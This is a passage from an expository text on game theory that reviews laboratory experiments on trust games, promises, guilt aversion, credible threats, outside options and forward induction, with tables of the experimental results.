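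The usual reply is that the approach gives up prediction, because almost any behaviour is rational given suitable beliefs. In the outside-option game, rationality rules out only the plan of going In and then playing B. Common belief in rationality at the start does not narrow this down, since player 2 may at first be certain that player 1 will stay out, and then expect B if he goes In. Rosenthal admits that he has no general method for finding the right probabilities, and calls this a major gap. But he thinks the game tree often contains too little information for a useful prediction. When player 2 has just seen player 1 act against his own interest, Rosenthal thinks it is hopeless to say what she should do without knowing more about the situation.

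The two approaches are closer than this exchange suggests. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's work on strong belief expresses EFR as an assumption about what players believe after each move, and Perea and Bonanno do the same for backward induction. Stalnaker's view allows either assumption, provided there is some reason beyond rationality itself to think that the players in a particular situation hold such beliefs.

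Treated this way, the assumptions also lead to different predictions. In Rosenthal's example, the number 0.4 measures how strongly people respond to differences in payoffs, and a researcher could estimate it from their choices. If players strongly believe in each other's rationality, player 2 should reliably answer In with L when player 1 has given up 2. She cannot be expected to do so reliably when he has given up only 0.5, because he could then reasonably be planning to play B. If she regards In as a slip, how much he gave up should matter much less.

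## What experiments show about promises and forward induction

Experiments can help show whether people treat a surprising move as a slip or as part of a plan. In a typical experiment, students play a small game for real money without learning who the other player is. The researchers control how much money each outcome pays, but a payoff in game theory covers everything a player cares about, which may include fairness, guilt or honesty. Researchers cannot observe these motives directly. When people depart from a prediction, they may be reasoning differently from the theory, or they may want something other than money.

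### Trust without promises

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) tested whether people would trust each other when nothing could enforce that trust. Two anonymous people start with $10 each. The first can send any part of their $10 to the second, the researchers triple the amount sent, and the second decides how much to send back. If both care only about their own money, the second returns nothing in the subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), so the first sends nothing.

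According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of the 32 first movers sent money, and the average was $5.16. They could not have been protecting a reputation, because they played only once and a double-blind procedure, described in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, kept everyone's decisions anonymous.

*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) cites Camerer's survey of such experiments, in which the average return to trust is around zero. Second movers therefore give back roughly what first movers sent, or about a third of what they receive. This is far more than nothing, but first movers still take a risk for no average gain. Ashraf et al. suggest that people might trust anyway because of social preferences and internalized norms.

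Prompting people to think strategically did not reduce the amounts they sent, so first movers do not seem to send money merely because they have overlooked the strategic problem. The evidence on shared history is less firm. Berg and colleagues also showed some participants how earlier ones had behaved, and reported conditions that strengthened the link between trust and reciprocity. A replication, *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, found weaker and more mixed patterns.

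### Written promises

The participants in that experiment could not make promises. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, added written messages to a simpler trust game. If player 1 stays out, each player gets $5. If player 1 goes in, player 2 can take $14 and leave player 1 with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die for player 1. Player 1 gets $12 unless the die shows a one, so a roll pays player 1 $10 on average. A player 1 who gets nothing can't tell whether player 2 took the $14 or rolled a one.

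In the experiment, 460 students in California each played once. In some sessions, player 2 could first write player 1 a message, and in some, each player got $7 instead of $5 if player 1 stayed out. Player 2 decided whether to roll without knowing whether player 1 had gone in, so the researchers recorded a choice from every player 2. If players care only about money, a promise to roll is not credible, because player 2 earns $14 by not rolling and $10 by rolling, so messages should make no difference.

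| Each player's payoff if player 1 stays out | Could player 2 write? | Player 1 went in | Player 2 rolled | Average value of going in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No | 56% | 44% | $4.44 |
| $5 | Yes | 74% | 67% | $6.67 |
| $7 | No | 23% | 25% | $2.50 |
| $7 | Yes | 47% | 49% | $4.90 |

The last column gives the average payoff from going in, which is the $10 that a roll is worth times the share of players who rolled. Without messages, going in paid less on average than staying out. With messages, it paid more than a sure $5 but still less than a sure $7.

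Of the 48 people in the role of player 2 who stated that they would roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. Even when staying out paid $7, going in was worth $8.33 on average after a promise and $1.60 without one. Some of this difference may arise because people who already intend to roll are more willing to say so. But this cannot explain why more people rolled overall when they could write.

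Player 1 went in 79% of the time after one of these promises and 37% of the time otherwise, and was right to treat the two cases differently. By Aumann's argument, the promises should have conveyed nothing, since a player 2 who plans to take the $14 also wants player 1 to go in. When player 1 wrote the message instead, only 39% of player 2s rolled, no more than in the game without messages.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repetition of the experiment, which addresses the possible objection that participants kept their word to look good to the researchers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

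### Disappointing someone or breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion. In their model, player 2 feels guilty about giving player 1 less than player 1 expected. Let *τ* be player 2's estimate of the probability that player 1 assigned to a roll, and let *γ* measure how sensitive player 2 is to guilt. Taking the money is worth 14 − 10*γτ* to player 2 and rolling is worth 10, so player 2 rolls if *γτ* is greater than 0.4. For example, a player 2 with a *γ* of 0.6 takes the money when *τ* is 0.5 but rolls when it is 0.8. If a promise raises player 1's expectations, and player 2 knows this, the promise can give player 2 a reason to keep it.

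To test this, the researchers asked those in the role of player 2 to guess what players who had gone in expected, and paid them for accuracy. In all five treatments, those who rolled made higher guesses. For example, when they could write and staying out paid $5, the average guess was 73% among those who rolled and 45% among the others. But the causation may run the other way, since people who intend to roll may assume that others expect it of them.

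Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of the promise from the effect of the expectation. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The two players exchanged short messages, usually promising each other to roll, before a random draw picked one of them to decide. The decider faced the same choice as before, with payoffs in euros, and the other player made no decision.

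Half of the deciders then got a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the new partner did not know. A decider could therefore meet someone who was expecting a roll because of somebody else's promise. These are the results for deciders who had themselves promised to roll, with their estimates of the partner's expectation on a scale from 0 to 1:

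| Partner at the time of the decision | Estimated expectation | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner who had received a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

The first group, deciders facing the person they had promised, rolled more often than the other two groups, which behaved alike. If deciders cared only about not disappointing people, the second group would have rolled as often as the first, and the third less often. Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own promises.

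Expectations may still matter. Even after Vanberg accounted for promises and switching, deciders who thought their partner expected a roll were more likely to roll, though this too may only mean that people project their own intentions onto others. The partners also took no risk in response to a promise. People might feel more responsible for someone's expectations if they had used a promise to persuade that person to give up a sure $5.

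### Kept promises and subgame perfection

Keeping a promise that would be empty if only money mattered does not necessarily violate subgame perfection. At the last decision in a trust game, player 2 only chooses between two outcomes, and every concept in this literature predicts that player 2 will choose the preferred one. If breaking a promise feels as bad as losing more than $4, player 2 prefers to roll, so the promise is credible. Going in and rolling is then an SPE, provided that player 1 expects player 2 to roll.

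These experiments therefore refute the joint assumption that players follow an SPE and care only about their own money. Dropping the assumption about money is often reasonable, but a theorist who can add any preference after seeing the choices can reconcile SPE with almost anything. An explanation that relies on other preferences needs support from a prediction that could have failed, such as that deciders in Jena would treat a new partner differently from the person they had made a promise to.

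SPE also requires player 1 to anticipate what player 2 will do, so player 1's choices are a further test. Charness and Dufwenberg asked those playing as player 1 what share of those playing as player 2 would roll. The average guess was within eight percentage points of the actual share in each of the four treatments in the first table, but individual guesses varied widely. When staying out paid $5 and nobody could write, those who went in expected 51% to roll, and those who stayed out expected 28%. A player who cares only about average earnings should go in if the probability of a roll is above 50%, so both groups' choices fit their beliefs. This looks more like rationalizability, in which players respond sensibly to different conjectures, than like an equilibrium with shared expectations.

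People's choices did not always fit their beliefs. When staying out paid $7 and there were no messages, the 11 people who went in expected only 36% to roll. They gave up a sure $7 for an expected payoff of about $3.60, which suggests that some of them had another motive or had not thought the choice through.

Once player 1 has gone in, player 2 faces the same decision whatever staying out would have paid. Yet in the sessions without messages, 44% of player 2s rolled when staying out would have paid $5, and only 25% did when it would have paid $7. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. If the difference is real, an option that player 1 has already rejected can affect what player 2 wants, and monetary payoffs alone are not enough to predict behaviour in a subgame.

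### Cheap and costly threats

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) varied how much a player loses by acting irrationally. Their participants were economics students at the University of Virginia who played each version once. In one game, player 1 either picks a safe outcome or lets player 2 decide. Player 2 can then cooperate, which is best for both, or punish player 1, which leaves both worse off. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 lets player 2 decide, and player 2 cooperates.

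When punishing was expensive for player 2, most first movers took the risk and nobody punished them. When it cost only 2 cents, a majority of first movers played safe, and only about a third of the 25 pairs reached the SPE outcome. Goeree and Holt then made the payoffs about five times as large but kept the cost of punishing at 2 cents, so player 2 chose between $3.50 and $3.48. This time, 80% of the pairs ended with the safe choice and 16% with the SPE outcome. In the remaining 4%, player 2 must have given up 2 cents to punish.

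A promise to cooperate in this game is credible under every concept considered here, because player 2 always earns more by keeping it. But player 1 has much to lose if player 2 acts carelessly or spitefully. The people Rosenthal asked about a hypothetical million dollars were cautious for the same reason, and these results show similar caution with real money.

In another pair of games, as in Selten's market example, player 1's risky choice lowers player 2's payoff, and player 2 can threaten to punish it. When carrying out the threat cost 40 cents, 88% of first movers made the risky choice and went unpunished. When it cost 2 cents, the 25 pairs divided about evenly between safe choices, risky choices that were punished and risky choices that were not. Player 2 therefore punished about half of the risky choices, so the first movers who believed the threat had good reason to.

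SPE makes the same prediction whether punishment costs 2 cents or 40, because a player who cares only about money would not give up either amount for nothing. Rosenthal's model of imperfectly reliable players fits the results better because it predicts that expensive mistakes are less common than cheap ones. But mistakes alone do not explain why player 2 punished more often in the market game than in the first game, because punishing cost 2 cents in both. Goeree and Holt suggest that player 2 may resent a move that lowers their earnings.

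*Credible Threats* (2025) develops this idea into a counterpart of guilt aversion. In its model, player 2 becomes frustrated and aggressive if player 1 enters unexpectedly. If player 2 threatens to punish entry and thinks player 1 believes the threat, player 2 expects player 1 to stay out. Entry would then make player 2 angry enough to punish even though punishing costs money, so the threat becomes credible.

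Goeree and Holt found a similar reluctance to accept low payoffs in bargaining. Player 1 demanded a share of $5, and if player 2 refused, player 2 could demand a share of a smaller sum. When the smaller sum was $2, subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted that player 1 would demand about $3, and the average demand was $2.83. When it was $0.50, the predicted demand was about $4.50, but the average was $3.38. Those in the role of player 2 often refused high demands in this second version, where refusing cost them little.

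### An outside option as a signal or a focal point

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had people play a version of the outside-option game. The option changed how people played, but they found only limited support for forward induction.

They attribute some of the effect to a focal point, an equilibrium that players choose because it stands out. Offering the option to only one player sets that player apart, and both may then regard that player's favorite equilibrium as the obvious one. This can happen even if neither player infers anything from the decision to turn the payment down.

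Experiments can separate these explanations by making the outside option nearly worthless, because forward induction then favors neither equilibrium. *The Power of an Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point* (Shahriar, 2011) reports that in earlier experiments, even an option worth less than either equilibrium made its owner's favorite equilibrium focal.

Player 2 might also have been returning a favor, since player 1's decision to play gave player 2 the chance of a higher payoff than the outside option. Shahriar designed an experiment without this motive and found that the focal-point effect was stronger.

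Describing one player as moving first can have a similar effect, even if the other player cannot see the move and the game is strategically equivalent to one with simultaneous choices. This fits Wang's result that slight doubts about who can observe whom may favor the first mover. The effect also complicates tests of money burning. The theory predicts that a player who could burn money but does not will get their favorite equilibrium. A focal point would lead to the same outcome, because only that player has the option and that player moves first. Behavior after someone burns money is more informative, but in theory no one should ever burn it.

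Other experiments are more favorable to forward induction. Where both players prefer the same equilibrium but it is risky, as in Aumann's game, people who turn down a relevant outside option mostly go on to reach it. The better equilibrium may of course be focal too. Shahriar (2014), in *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction*, examined how forward induction interacts with other differences between the players, including differences that arise during an initially symmetric game. An earlier version had the title *Forward Induction Works!*

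Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) tested forward induction in market-entry games. In one game, forward induction gives the entrant the advantage, but the incumbent usually kept the market. Even so, the researchers found strong evidence that forward induction influenced most participants. People may therefore draw inferences from particular moves without reaching the outcome the full theory predicts.

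### Explaining a computer's moves

Coordination games have several equilibria, so a focal point can always help people choose one. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge avoided this problem with games in which players see every earlier move. Participants played against a computer that sometimes gave up a prize at the start.

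As in the earlier game with four decisions, the best reply to such a move can differ between backward induction and extensive-form rationalizability (EFR). Participants as a group tended to choose the EFR reply. They acted as if the computer wanted a larger prize than the one it had given up, even when it could get that prize only if the participant later made an irrational choice.

Ghosh and colleagues do not regard this as proof that participants reasoned by forward induction. Participants may have made the same choices by considering only the rest of the game and how willing the computer was to take risks, without thinking about the prize it had already given up.

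### The same choice for different reasons

Goeree and Holt's signaling games show how easily a choice can match forward induction by accident. A sender is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and chooses Left or Right. The responder sees this signal but not the type, and picks one of three replies. The sender's payoffs from the three replies are:

| Sender | After Left | After Right |
|---|---|---|
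| **Type A** | 300, 0, 500 | 450, 150, 1,000 |
| **Type B, first version** | 500, 300, 300 | 450, 0, 0 |
| **Type B, second version** | 300, 300, 300 | 450, 0, 0 |

The first version has an equilibrium in which both types choose Left, because the responder would take Right as a sign of type B and give the second reply. Forward induction rejects this equilibrium. Type B gets 500 in it and could never get more from Right, while type A gets 300 and could get more, so the responder should expect type A after Right. That leaves the equilibrium in which type A chooses Right and type B chooses Left. In the experiment, 7 of the 10 type A senders chose Right and all the type B senders chose Left.

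In the second version, this pattern is no longer an equilibrium, because type B would rather imitate type A and get 450. But 10 of the 13 type A senders still chose Right, and 9 of the 11 type B senders chose Left. Both results fit a much simpler rule, in which senders treat the three replies as equally likely and choose the message with the higher average payoff. That message is Right for type A and Left for type B. Someone who had seen only the first version could have mistaken this rule for forward induction.

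People may also follow an argument for a few steps and then stop. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, two players each name a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays the other a fixed reward. Naming 180 is the only rationalizable choice whatever the reward, since each player wants to go just below the other. With a reward of 180, nearly 80% of the 50 participants chose it. With a reward of 5, about the same share chose 300. Reaching 180 in that case takes 120 rounds of deleting the highest remaining number, while forward induction in the outside-option game takes only three rounds. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt that people follow long chains of reasoning than that they follow short ones.

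Asking players what they expect, as Charness and Dufwenberg did, narrows down the explanations for their choices. If player 2 chooses L after In but does not expect T, forward induction cannot be the reason. But a player 2 who does expect T may have inferred it from the payment player 1 gave up, or may regard player 1's favorite equilibrium as the obvious one.

Off-path promises are harder to study because few people reach the point where they would have to keep them. Researchers can ask everyone for a plan in advance, as in the trust game with messages. But a player who plans a response to an unexpected move has not been surprised by it, and may not yet have considered why anyone would make it.
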